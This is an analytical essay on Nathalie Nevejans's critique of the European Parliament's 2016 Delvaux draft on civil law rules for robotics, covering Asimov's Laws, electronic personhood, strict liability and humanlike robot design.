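# Nathalie Nevejans's critique of Asimov's laws and humanlike robots in the Delvaux report

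## The draft resolution and the study Nevejans wrote about it

In 2015 and 2016 a committee of the European Parliament worked out recommendations on the law that should apply to robots. The main question was who should pay when a machine acting on its own injures somebody. Mady Delvaux, a member of the Parliament (MEP) from Luxembourg, drafted the recommendations in May 2016. Most of her text deals with liability, insurance, research, data protection and jobs. It also contains a clause that directs the Laws of Robotics, the rules that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's fiction, at the people who design real robots. Another clause invites the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider making some robots "electronic persons". The French jurist Nathalie Nevejans criticised both ideas in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study that the same committee had requested.

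### From the working group to the vote

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee handles civil law and the ethical questions that new technologies raise. On 20 January 2015 it decided to set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence, mainly to draft civil law rules. The group also included MEPs from the committees for industry, the internal market and employment, and it consulted outside experts. Delvaux was the rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's text and steers it through amendment. Her draft report, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), is dated 31 May 2016.

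Six other committees then gave opinions. The Legal Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The full Parliament debated it on 15 February and adopted it the next day as the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

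The published figures for that last vote differ. The European Parliament's summary in its procedure file, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The Parliament's press release, which appears in EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017), gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* gives the same figures as the press release. The majority was more than three to one on either count.

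Delvaux was still unhappy. Her draft had urged member states to seriously consider a general basic income, but the final text left that passage out. Agence Europe quotes her complaint on Twitter that a "coalition of the right" had refused an open debate. The Asimov clause seems to have been much less contentious. The contents list of the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the sitting's minutes, shows separate roll-call votes on the clauses about jobs and the legal nature of robots, but none on the Asimov clause.

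### What the resolution could do

Normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament ask it for a proposal. A resolution that does so is called a legislative own-initiative resolution. The Commission may refuse but must give its reasons, according to EU Reporter.

Before anything in Delvaux's draft could bind a robot maker, the full Parliament had to adopt the text and the Commission had to agree to propose a directive, the kind of EU law that obliges member states to bring their own law into line. The Parliament and the national governments, meeting in the Council, then had to pass the directive, and each member state had to put it into effect. The personhood clause, paragraph 31(f), was even further from becoming law. It is the last of six options in the draft report whose implications the Commission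 was to explore while assessing the impact of a future law.

A clause's position in the text also matters. A resolution opens with recitals, lettered clauses that begin with "whereas" and give reasons without requiring anything. The numbered paragraphs that follow contain the Parliament's opinions and requests, and most open with a verb such as "considers" or "calls on". The draft has 25 recitals (there is no W) and 38 paragraphs. An annex then sets out what the directive should contain and presents a Charter on Robotics. The Charter consists of a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and two "licences", one for designers and one for users.

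The Asimov clause is a recital in a non-binding resolution, so it cannot order anybody to do anything, although a reader could easily take its "must" for an order to the industry. No numbered paragraph repeats it, and Asimov's name does not occur in the Charter. Nevejans wrote that the motion "hopes to enforce" the Laws among designers, which seems too strong for a recital. The clause could still influence how the Commission and the public understood the subject, which is a smaller but real complaint.

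Nevejans's analysis of the Charter's legal value was stronger. She pointed out that neither "charter" nor "code of good conduct" is a legal term, and that Delvaux's code is expressly voluntary. Such a code may bind people who write it into a contract, but it cannot bind outsiders, such as robot buyers. She cited a 1993 judgment by the commercial division of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. A company had failed to follow a code of practice, and the judges held that nobody could impose obligations on it that its contract did not contain. By the same reasoning, the licence for designers, although worded as "you should", would have only moral force until somebody made it part of a contract. Nevejans also worried that grouping codes and licences of different force under one heading would make the whole hard to interpret.

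### Legal personality and strict liability

Legal personality, one of two legal terms that recur throughout the dispute, is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts, and suing or being sued. People have it because they are human. Lawmakers also gave it to companies, which always act through people, because it was useful to treat a company as a single holder of rights and debts. Robots do not have legal personality, and if one causes damage today, the claim goes to its maker, owner or user.

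Strict liability is liability without fault. Ordinarily, an injured person has to show that somebody was careless. If a delivery robot runs over a pedestrian's foot, for example, the pedestrian might have to show that the owner had ignored a warning light. The EU's 1985 product liability directive dropped the need to prove carelessness, but the pedestrian still had to prove the injury, a defect in the robot, and a causal link between them. Paragraph 27 of the draft report would also drop the need to prove a defect, requiring proof only of the injury and a causal link to the robot's harmful behaviour. This makes the most difference with machines that learn, which may cause unforeseen harm even when nobody can point to a faulty part.

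Strict liability determines what a victim has to prove but leaves open who pays. Because it doesn't require the robot to pay, a legislator can adopt it without changing the law on legal personality, which is roughly what Nevejans recommended.

### Nevejans's commission

Nevejans worked at the Université d'Artois in northern France, in a research centre on law, ethics and procedure. Her treatise on civil robotics, *Traité de droit et d'éthique de la robotique civile*, was due to appear in December 2016. The study relies heavily on the treatise, and many of its footnotes refer to the treatise's numbered sections. There are more than 1,380 of these sections, while the study has 29 pages including references. This difference in length accounts for some of the study's abruptness. On human liberty, for instance, Nevejans wrote that she had no room to substantiate her argument fully, but she still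 gave her conclusion.

The Legal Affairs Committee requested the study, and one of the Parliament's policy departments commissioned, supervised and published it. Nevejans completed the manuscript, in French, in October 2016. The study carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the author's and do not necessarily reflect the Parliament's official position. The Parliament's position did differ from hers. The resolution it adopted some four months after she completed the manuscript still contained, in amended wording, both the Asimov recital and the personhood clause.

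### What she welcomed and what she rejected

"The time has come to legislate," Nevejans wrote in her summary, though she thought robots required more change in some areas of law than in others. In her view, copyright law needed only adjustment to cope with works that robots produce, but whole chapters of civil liability law might need rethinking. She approved of Delvaux's plan to legislate for developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years and to revise the law if technology advanced faster than forecast.

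She also supported a common European definition of autonomous robots, but thought that surgical robots and drones, both covered by the draft, did not easily fit the proposed one. Surgical robots such as the Da Vinci mostly work under a surgeon's remote control, and most drones have a pilot. Delvaux had defined autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions "independently of external control or influence". Nevejans found this coherent and liked that it described autonomy as purely technological, but she would have removed "or influence" because a robot makes its decisions on the basis of outside stimuli.

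On liability she called the strict liability paragraph "very interesting" and suggested a name for the regime, "vicarious liability for the robot(s)", to make plain that a person answers for the machine. She gave full support to the rule that victims should not receive less because a non-human agent did the damage. Insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund behind it, seemed to her a far better way to pay victims than making the robot liable. Nevejans then tried to say who should answer in particular cases:

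- If the robot came with open source software, the person who programmed the harmful application should answer.
- If the harm goes back to an error in design or production, the designer or producer should.
- If the robot does damage in use or while still learning, its user or owner should.
- If several shops have hired the same self-learning robot in turn, and nobody can tell which of them taught it the harmful behaviour, the firm that hired it out should answer unless there is evidence to the contrary.

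She had reservations even here. Paragraph 28 would have divided liability according to how much instruction a robot had received and how autonomous it was, and she doubted that judges with little knowledge of the technology could apply it. She also raised a good practical objection to any special regime for autonomous robots. The parties would argue over whether a given machine fell under it, courts would need an expert to decide, and cases would become slower and more expensive. She suggested applying the new rules to all robots as one remedy.

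Nevejans endorsed the call for an ethical framework and offered nine principles of her own for the humans who design, make and use robots. The first is protection from physical harm, which she based on the protection of human dignity in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The others include a right to refuse care from a robot, protection from emotional manipulation, equal access to robots, and limits on technologies that enhance human abilities.

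The passages Nevejans rejected make up a small part of the draft. She objected to recital L for using Asimov's Laws and for raising the prospect of self-aware robots without alarm. She disliked the term "smart robot". She disagreed with the suggestion in recital S that a machine could be responsible for its own acts, and she rejected electronic personhood outright. In her summary, she attributed the trouble over liability to "fanciful visions about robots".

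### Dates and numbering

Every clause Nevejans attacked comes from the draft of May 2016. The 2017 resolution was written after her study and differs from the draft on several points she had raised, so it is a mistake to describe her as a critic of the resolution. Not all the changes were ones she wanted. Delvaux had proposed strict liability as the rule, but the European Parliament asked the Commission to evaluate whether to use that or a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects.

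The numbering makes the slip easier to make. The adopted text has 35 recitals and 68 paragraphs, so most clauses moved, and some letters now refer to a different subject. Recital T is about the legal category of robots in the draft, but about Asimov in the adopted resolution. In the committee's version of January 2017, the Asimov recital is U. Nevejans's study also mostly calls recitals "paragraphs", so its "paragraph L" is recital L.

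| Subject | Draft report, May 2016 | Adopted resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Laws | Recital L | Recital T |
| Robots' growing similarity to agents | Recital Q | Recital Z |
| Definition of autonomy | Recital R | Recital AA |
| Autonomous robots as more than simple tools | Recital S | Recital AB |
| The legal category of robots | Recital T | Recital AC |
| Strict liability | Paragraph 27 | Paragraphs 53 and 54 |
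| Electronic persons | Paragraph 31(f) | Paragraph 59(f) |

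## Why Nevejans held that Asimov's Laws cannot guide designers

Isaac Asimov introduced his Laws of Robotics in the short story "Runaround" in 1942 and reprinted it in the collection *I, Robot* in 1950. His robots have to obey three rules, and in the 1980s he added a "zeroth" rule that outranks them:

- **Zeroth Law:** a robot may not harm humanity, or let humanity come to harm by doing nothing.
- **First Law:** a robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
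- **Second Law:** a robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
- **Third Law:** a robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Delvaux reproduced all four Laws in a footnote to recital L of her draft. The footnote gives the story's title as "Runabout". According to the recital, until robots become self-aware, "if ever", the Laws "must be regarded as being directed at" the people who design, produce and operate robots, because nobody can convert the Laws into machine code. Nevejans's reply takes up less than two pages. Part of it concerns robot self-awareness, and the rest gives two arguments against using the Laws at all.

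### A device for making plots

Nevejans began by arguing that Asimov wrote the Laws as a "pseudo-legal literary tool" to explain, within his stories, why humans stay in control of robots. He deliberately left them vague so that plots could depend on how they were interpreted, and he never intended to write law. She concluded that they are not true legal principles, whether or not a programmer could code them.

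Asimov's intentions don't establish that his Laws cannot guide designers, because a legislature can enact a sentence from any source, and it then binds like any other law. The argument therefore has to rest on the Laws' vagueness. Nevejans (2017), in *Comment protéger l'homme face aux robots*, relied more heavily on this point, arguing that unclear ethical rules will produce many conflicts. She added that the Parliament had never explained why it needed the Laws, which is a fair complaint.

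Asimov's Laws are obscure in several ways, some of which Księżak and Wojtczak (2020) list in *Prawa Asimova, czyli science fiction jako fundament nowego prawa cywilnego*. It is unclear whether "harm" includes distress or damage to property, how a robot would tell a painful treatment from an assault, whether it must obey anybody or only people entitled to give it orders, and whether it should stop a person who wants to die to save somebody else.

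Still, lawyers often work with vague terms such as "reasonable care", which courts have made usable by deciding thousands of cases. The nearest thing to case law on Asimov's Laws is his fiction, and there the Laws keep going wrong. In *Law-abiding robots*, a comment published by the Oxford Martin School, Sandberg (2016) pointed out that the typical mystery in these stories is how a robot could misbehave while following the Laws. He took the stories to show that rigid rules do not guarantee predictable behaviour. This unpredictability seems a better reason than vagueness to keep the Laws out of a resolution.

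### Rules for robots and rules for people

Nevejans's other argument depends on a distinction between roboethics and machine ethics. Roboethics consists of rules for the humans who design, make and use robots, such as a rule that hospitals must service their care robots. Gianmarco Veruggio named it in connection with a European research workshop in 2002, roboticists endorsed the term at San Remo in 2004, and a first "roadmap" for the field followed in 2006.

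Machine ethics consists of rules that the robot itself is meant to follow. In her 2017 article, Nevejans gave the example of a driverless car that is about to crash and must either run over a child or kill its passenger. In 2016 she thought machine ethics was still only theoretical, because even autonomous robots could not make moral decisions. She added in 2017 that a robot that could calculate an ethical answer would still not understand the moral choice it was making.

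Asimov's Laws are a kind of machine ethics because they bind robots, but Recital L applies them to people. Nevejans concluded that the recital rests on a "misinterpretation" of the Laws, which were never meant for humans.

This charge probably fails, because Delvaux seems to have known whom Asimov's Laws were for and to have redirected them. There would be no need to write that the Laws "must be regarded as" addressing designers if Delvaux thought they already did. The recital also gives a reason for the change of addressee, which is that the Laws cannot be coded.

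Nevejans had a respectable precedent for holding people responsible. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield recalled that he and his colleagues had treated human responsibility as fundamental when they drafted the Principles of Robotics in 2010. In their text, which *M5 Readings* reproduces, they call for turning rules for robots into rules for those who "design, sell and use" them. But the group then wrote five new rules instead of keeping Asimov's wording and applying it to people.

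Sandberg also read recital L as redirecting the Laws from robots to humans, and called its claim "simultaneously insightful and wrong-headed". He agreed that nobody can program the Laws as they are commonly stated, and that for now the moral and legal burden lies entirely on humans. But he thought the drafters had missed that engineers can build parts of our legal and moral codes into software, such as a driverless car that tries to follow traffic rules. He also considered it a "rhetorical blunder" to mention Asimov and self-aware robots, because journalists would read strange things into the text.

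His point about software weakens the distinction Nevejans relied on, because a designer's duty may be to make a robot behave in a certain way. In that case, a rule of roboethics contains a rule of machine ethics.

### What a designer would have to do

If the report deliberately redirected the Laws from robots to people, we still need to ask whether they make sensible duties for people. The table goes through each Law as an illustration. Nevejans did not do this herself, and the table's substitutions are not hers.

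| Law | With "designer" in place of "robot" | Resulting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | A designer may not harm humanity, or let it come to harm by doing nothing | A duty that nobody could measure or ever finish performing |
| First | A designer may not injure anyone, or let anyone come to harm by doing nothing | A duty to rescue everybody, even where no robot is involved |
| Second | A designer must obey human orders, unless somebody would come to harm | Servitude to every customer and passer-by |
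| Third | A designer must protect their own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law | A duty to stay alive that gives way to other people's orders |

Delvaux cannot have meant this. On Sandberg's more charitable reading, people must make sure that robots don't harm anyone, do what they are told or what they should do, and avoid breaking expensive things, including themselves. These are sensible aims, but they don't tell a designer how safe a robot must be.

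In 2017, Nevejans mentioned the case of a robot lawnmower that leaves the lawn and injures a child. If the First Law is redirected to designers, the mower's designer has failed because the child is hurt. The designer would have failed just as badly if the mower had kept cutting grass while the child fell into a pond.

A court applying the 1985 product liability directive would ask whether the mower was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect in the circumstances. It could consider how the maker presented the mower, what uses were foreseeable and when it went on the market. Nevejans noted that poor safety systems or insufficient warnings could count as defects. The parties may still disagree about whether the mower was defective, but a designer can work to this standard before it goes on sale by testing the boundary sensor, adding a cut-out and warning the buyer.

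In 2017 Nevejans went further and argued that a robot unpredictable enough to be dangerous should count as defective, which would make its producer liable. She reasoned that whoever profits from an activity should bear its risks, and that liability would lead producers to try to limit unpredictability at the source. She allowed an exception for a robot whose benefits no other technology could match, provided someone had weighed those benefits against the risks to society.

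Księżak and Wojtczak, who teach law at the University of Łódź, did examine the Laws one by one as a possible basis for civil law. They discussed the resolution as adopted and largely accepted that its Laws are directed at people, so their conclusion does not depend on the charge of misinterpretation.

They found the Zeroth Law useless in civil law, because "humanity" cannot sue for damages, and better suited to criminal or administrative law. The First Law amounts to the old principle of *neminem laedere*, that one must not injure others, and each legal system already has its own rules about which injuries deserve compensation. Much harm is lawful. For example, a program that wins at poker makes its opponents poorer, and an effective cleaning robot may put a worker out of a job.

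They found the ban on harm through inaction more problematic. If a medical robot had to help everyone it could, it could operate only as a free public facility. And one can hardly expect a Roomba vacuum cleaner to save a person drowning in the bath.

They thought the Second Law should protect only people entitled to give the robot orders, and that those people could rely on ordinary claims for breach of contract or under a warranty. As long as robots are property, the Third Law protects the owner's investment, which is also a matter for a warranty. The Laws also leave gaps. For example, the First Law protects only human beings, so it does not cover damage a robot does to a company's property.

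Księżak and Wojtczak concluded that the reference to Asimov has no normative force and is redundant because the same values appear elsewhere in the resolution. They suspected that the Parliament was still attached to the humanlike robot of popular culture, but their legal analysis is good without this guess about motives.

They also report an alternative that Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed in 2009. Its first law forbids humans to deploy a robot unless the system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. A designer could work with this law, but it keeps almost none of Asimov's wording.

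### Dignity in place of the Laws

Nevejans wanted to build roboethics on human dignity, which is inviolable under Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 3 adds a right to respect for physical and mental integrity. She cited two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, *SW v. United Kingdom* (1995) and *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002), to show that dignity also underlies the European Convention on Human Rights. Her example of a breach is a care robot that injures patients because of faulty settings or a lack of maintenance.

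Dignity covers more than injury, which is its main advantage over the First Law. An elderly person may find a feeding robot unbearable even if it never hurts them. Nevejans argued that dignity gives patients a right to refuse such care and requires that they consent beforehand. In her 2017 article she described a robot that automatically lifts food to a person's mouth without regard to what they need or can manage, and wrote that the inhumanity lies in how people use the machine.

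Dignity is not a precise term either. To show its power, Nevejans quoted an essay by P. Martens whose title calls dignity the maid-of-all-work of constitutional courts, but such a broad concept gives engineers little guidance. Article 51 of the EU Charter also addresses the Charter to EU institutions and to member states applying EU law, not to robot manufacturers. Somebody therefore has to turn dignity into duties for designers, as they would with Asimov's Laws.

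By 2017 Nevejans wanted legislators to enact general roboethical principles, as France had done for bioethics in 1994, and to let the robotics professions adapt them to their own practice. Courts have been interpreting at least one such principle, dignity, for decades.

### Her own rule of obedience

One of Nevejans's nine principles closely resembles Asimov's Laws. She worried about robots that restrict people for their own good, such as one that stops an alcoholic from drinking, and proposed that a person should always be able to make a robot obey. If an order might endanger the user or others, the robot should first give a warning suited to the person's age and understanding. It should also have an "absolute veto" when third parties could be in danger.

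Nevejans's 2016 principle is the Second Law, limited by part of the First. It differs from Asimov's laws when people endanger only themselves. In 2017 she imagined a robotic wheelchair whose user orders it towards a precipice. Asimov's robot would have to refuse, because the First Law outranks the order. Under Nevejans's principle, the wheelchair would warn the user and then obey. She compared this to medicine, where a doctor cannot impose treatment even to save the patient's life. Her 2017 version adds an exception for people who are mentally unable to understand the consequences of their orders. Her principle also contains no general duty to rescue and no duty of self-preservation. At least for people who value liberty, these changes improve on Asimov's laws.

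But both of her own objections also apply to the principle. "Could be in danger" is about as vague as "harm". A driverless car puts third parties in some danger whenever it moves, so a veto applied literally would never let it move. The principle also describes how a robot should behave, which is how she defined machine ethics. The obvious defence is that the duty falls on the designer, who must build the warning and the veto into the machine. This is a good defence, and Delvaux could have defended recital L in the same way.

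### What the draft told designers to do

Nevejans's complaint matters less because designers have guidance beyond recital L. That recital is not binding, and under recital M, which follows it, other rules are "nevertheless" needed. The practical advice is in the Charter on Robotics annexed to the European Parliament's draft, and none of it relies on Asimov.

The code for engineers starts from beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, which are familiar principles of medical ethics. Non-maleficence sounds like the First Law, since robots "should not harm a human". But the code adds two qualifications that Asimov never made: the risk of harm should normally be no greater than in ordinary life, and researchers should assess and manage any risk they cannot avoid. The code also treats humans, "not robots, as the responsible agents".

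The licence for designers is more concrete. Designers should:

- fit obvious opt-out mechanisms, or kill switches;
- make it possible to reconstruct the steps by which a robot reached a decision;
- make sure that people can recognise a robot as a robot;
- get a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment.

Paragraph 7 of the draft bases the ethical framework partly on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and names human dignity. The draft therefore already included the foundation that Nevejans proposed in place of Asimov's laws, but not the detailed principles she built on it.

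Winfield thought the code of conduct was the report's most important recommendation. Sandberg liked the concrete ideas but saw little theory connecting them. In 2017, Nevejans doubted that engineers would follow a voluntary code their own profession had not written.

It is unclear why Delvaux wanted to use Asimov's Laws. In Robohub's *A European perspective on robot law*, she credited RoboLaw, a European research project on regulating robotics, with laying "the cornerstone" of the Parliament's work. But according to Robohub's *RoboLaw why and how to regulate robotics*, the project did not try to develop or replace Asimov's Laws. It rejected any single set of rules for machines as different as prostheses and driverless vehicles.

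### How the clause survived

Members of the European Parliament proposed changes to the draft in October 2016, including two to recital L (European Parliament, *Amendment 1*, 2016). In amendment 73, Eleftherios Synadinos proposed deleting the recital. He gave no reasons in the amendment, but he also wanted to delete recital A, about Frankenstein's monster and the golem, so he may have wanted to remove all the fiction from the text.

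In amendment 74, Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni kept Asimov's Laws but removed the words about self-aware robots. They added that the processes by which robots acquire "built-in autonomy" and the possibility of self-learning should be subject to the Laws.

The European Parliament adopted something close to this as recital T. The recital still directs the Laws at designers, producers and operators, now "including robots assigned with built-in autonomy and self-learning", and it keeps the reason about machine code. The wording is clumsy, since it seems to list robots among the people who design them. It is also milder than amendment 74, because it no longer subjects the processes of giving a robot autonomy to the Laws. The added words only make clear that the recital covers robots that learn. A flat duty to prevent all harm would be hardest to meet for those robots, because the designer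 cannot foresee everything they will learn.

A smaller edit corrected the story's title in the footnote to "Runaround", though the footnote still dates the story to 1943. Another deleted the word "nevertheless" from the recital after the Asimov clause, as Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg had proposed in amendment 77. This removed the draft's small admission that the Laws would not be enough.

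In 2017, Nevejans repeated both her arguments against the adopted text. She was surprised that a parliamentary resolution contained a literary device, and she still held that Asimov had written his Laws for robots.

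## Her objections to words that make robots seem human

Nevejans objected to recital L partly because it treats the prospect of self-aware robots so calmly. She also thought that the term "smart robot" would lead the public to believe in thinking machines, and that vulnerable people might come to see a robot that displays emotions as a person. All of these complaints involve anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that are not human, though her study seems never to use the word.

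### Autonomous, smart and conscious

Autonomy, smartness and consciousness are distinct but easily confused. Delvaux (2016), in *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, described an autonomous robot as one that takes decisions and carries them out without outside control. A smart robot, according to the 2012 technical standard ISO 8373, performs tasks by sensing its environment or interacting with external sources, and adapts its behaviour. A conscious robot would be aware of itself or have experiences. A drone that swerves around trees unaided while a pilot steers it is smart by the ISO definition but barely autonomous. A robot lawnmower may be both smart and autonomous, but nobody thinks it is conscious.

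Nevejans accepted the term "autonomous robot" despite her objections to other words in this vocabulary, because purely technological autonomy does not come from any consciousness in the machine. She compared this kind of autonomy with "operational autonomy", a notion she found in a report by CERNA, a French committee on research ethics in digital technology.

Nevejans had a point in wanting to remove "or influence" from the definition of autonomy. Read literally, the words would mean that no robot with sensors is autonomous. When a driverless car brakes for a pedestrian, for example, the pedestrian has influenced its decision. The European Parliament kept the words.

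Most surgical robots and drones are hardly autonomous, because people operate them, but Nevejans still wanted the EU to address the safety of surgical robots and the training of surgeons. The adopted text distinguishes degrees of control a little better than the draft. It refers to the "supervised autonomy" of medical robots and leaves the final decision on treatment to a human surgeon.

The draft did not clearly separate autonomy from smartness. Paragraph 1 calls for a definition of "smart autonomous robots", and the first characteristic listed for a smart robot is that it "acquires autonomy" through sensors or by exchanging data.

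### Why she rejected "smart robot"

Engineers use the word "smart" in an ordinary sense. Early industrial robots repeated fixed movements on a production line. Once robots were used outside factories, nobody could program every situation in advance, so researchers gave them sensors and made them adapt. ISO 8373 gives modest examples: an industrial robot that uses a vision sensor to pick up and position an object, a mobile robot that avoids collisions, and a legged robot that walks over uneven ground.

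South Korea uses the term in a statute on developing and distributing robots. In the English translation that Nevejans cites, the statute covers a device that perceives its environment, "discerns circumstances" and "moves voluntarily". The word "voluntarily" implies that the machine has a will, which lends some support to her worry about vocabulary, but she paraphrased the word as "by itself" and did not comment on it.

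Nevejans agreed that the term "smart robot" poses no difficulty in theory, but she worried about its effect on people who are not engineers. She wrote that the legend of the Golem, ancient Greek tales and the novels that reworked them have taught people in the West to fear that humanity will lose control of its creations. A law about smart robots might heighten this fear. It might also lead people to buy a machine and be disappointed that it isn't smart in the human sense. And it could suggest that conscious, thinking or almost human robots already exist outside science fiction.

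These effects are plausible, but she offered no surveys or sales figures to show that any of them occurs. Her best evidence about the word itself is an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy, who linked smart robots with human extinction. But she conceded that Joy meant robots far more capable than those in the draft.

Nevejans said that people in the Far East do not share the Western fear of robots. She cited *Astro Boy*, a post-war Japanese manga series with a robot hero, and the Shinto view, as she described it, that robots have a soul like everything else. She said this was why South Korea had thought about robot law so early. But both examples are Japanese, and she did not explain how they would have shaped a Korean statute. A wish to build up an industry seems enough to explain the law, whose title contains the words "development and distribution promotion".

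Research gives the contrast little support. In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007), Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues surveyed 467 people from seven countries about negative attitudes to robots. The Americans had the most positive attitude and the Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Around half of the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample was not representative of any country.

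Europeans were not especially hostile to robots either. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), 70% of EU respondents had a positive view of robots, but 60% wanted to ban them from caring for children, elderly people or disabled people. This looks more like an objection to particular uses than a general dread of artificial creatures.

The argument from fear would also count against "autonomous robot", which sounds at least as alarming as "smart robot" to someone worried about losing control. If the draft's definition makes "autonomous" harmless, its definition of "smart" should do the same. A better reason for keeping only "autonomous" is that who controls a machine bears on who should pay for the damage it does, whereas "smart" adds little to a liability rule.

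Translation may have weakened her objection for English readers. She wrote in French, and the English version of her study quotes the draft as defining an "intelligent robot", where the English draft has "smart robot". The French draft therefore probably used *intelligent*, which is a stronger word than "smart". English speakers call phones smart without meaning that they think.

### Self-aware robots

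Nevejans questioned how anyone could detect self-awareness in a machine, since it is already difficult to prove that a human being is conscious. She argued that if people did accept that a machine was conscious, they would have to respect its basic rights. She also predicted that conscious robots would "by extension" become more powerful, faster, more intelligent and almost immortal, and that humanity might collapse or even perish through natural selection. She wanted the law to treat any research that aims at machine consciousness, or leads to it indirectly, as potentially dangerous and to regulate it strictly.

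The points about proof and rights are sound enough, and neither depends on fiction. Nevejans notes elsewhere in the study that people who want legal personality for animals already rely on the claim that some animals are conscious and can suffer.

The prediction of destruction is weaker because a conscious machine would not necessarily be powerful. Mice are probably conscious but do not threaten civilisation, while a chess program can beat every human player without, as far as anyone knows, being conscious. The danger depends on what a machine can do. Recital I of the draft warned separately of that danger, saying that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity and escape human control.

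The prediction also fits badly with her demand that lawmakers set science fiction aside, because she blamed Western fears on stories in which a creation destroys its maker. She defended the fear as now "rooted in reality", citing warnings about AI from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2014 and 2015. This defence is partly fair, because a danger can be real even if novelists described it first. But if the fear is justified, a word that arouses it is not misleading, and her case against "smart robot" is somewhat weaker.

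Nevejans made some use of fiction in her own work. On the rights of conscious machines, she referred readers to her chapter in a 2016 book about law and science fiction. The chapter's title begins "The robot that wanted to become a man". Presumably she thought that stories could raise legal questions but should not be used to answer them.

Her proposed regulation would be difficult to apply in practice because of her own point about proof. A regulator can identify a project that announces machine consciousness as its goal, but if nobody can tell when a machine is conscious, it is much harder to identify research that might produce consciousness indirectly. Self-replicating nanorobots, her other example of research that needs strict control, are easier to regulate because an inspector can observe whether a robot copies itself.

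### Feigned emotions and real attachment

One of Nevejans's nine proposed ethical principles would protect people from manipulation by robots. She explained that engineers try to overcome fear of robots by building ones that stir people's emotions. They may give a robot a childlike face, then vary its expressions, gestures and voice to see what people accept most readily. She acknowledged that such robots make interaction easier and mentioned their use with autistic children.

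The emotions a robot shows are fake, and Nevejans worried that people would forget that the machine cannot feel anything. They might bond with it as they would with another human being. She was thinking especially of elderly, sick or disabled people, and of children and troubled teenagers, who might come to see the robot as a person. Strictly speaking, a robot without a mind cannot feign an emotion either. Its designers create the appearance of emotion, so the principle has to apply to them.

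She had separate doubts about robots that closely imitate people. She cited the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 "uncanny valley" theory that small imperfections become more repellent as a robot looks more human. She also foresaw legal and ethical problems if somebody gave a robot the face of a living or dead person.

Her main example of attachment is American soldiers who grew fond of their robots, which raised the concern that a soldier might risk their life for one. The news article she cited describes interviews by Julie Carpenter, a University of Washington researcher, with 23 people who worked in bomb disposal. Bomb-disposal robots generally look more like small tracked vehicles than like people, and the soldiers knew they were machines. People can therefore become attached to a robot that doesn't look human, even when they know what it is.

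This gives her principle a purpose that the draft's Charter did not cover. Delvaux's licence for designers already included duties not to "deceive or exploit (vulnerable) users" and to make robots recognisable as robots. Those duties address false beliefs, but they do little for someone who knows that a robot is a machine and still becomes dependent on it.

Nevejans stated her principle on manipulation only as an aim, not as a rule, so a designer cannot tell whether a childlike face is acceptable, even on a robot meant for autistic children. For her next principle, on preserving social ties, she did propose a rule, that a robot may not entirely replace human beings.

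Recent evidence on humanlike presentation is mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users, which suggests that a humanlike manner alone does not cause dependence. This advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice.

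Across all the conditions, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants largely chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. The experiment also tested chatbots without bodies, and it was not designed around the children and frail patients who most concerned Nevejans. Still, it suggests that a rule against manipulation should take into account how long and how heavily people use a machine, as well as how human it seems.

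Humanlike presentation can also change whom people blame. In *The mind in the machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a self-driving car, and some had the same self-driving car with a name, a gender and a human voice. All had an accident that another driver had clearly caused. People whose self-driving car had a name, gender and voice trusted it more, and blamed it less for the accident, than people with the plain self-driving car.

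This matters for liability because a friendly voice might make victims or witnesses too forgiving of a faulty product. But the experiment varied the product's name and voice, not the wording of a law, so it supports Nevejans's concern about design more than her concern about the term "smart robot".

### How the wording changed

Several descriptions in the adopted resolution make robots sound less human than they did in the draft.

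| Subject | Draft report | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that robots take (recital Q, later Z) | "independent" | "quasi-independent" |
| How people teach robots (paragraph 28, later 56) | "education" by a "teacher" | "training" by a "trainer" |
| Harm under strict liability (paragraph 27, later 54) | "harmful behaviour" | "harmful functioning" |
| Decisions that could justify electronic personality (paragraph 31(f), later 59(f)) | "smart autonomous decisions" | "autonomous decisions" |
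| Definition of a smart robot (paragraph 1) | Nothing about life | "absence of life in the biological sense" |
| Emotional attachment to robots (new paragraph 3) | No paragraph on it | Calls for "special attention" |

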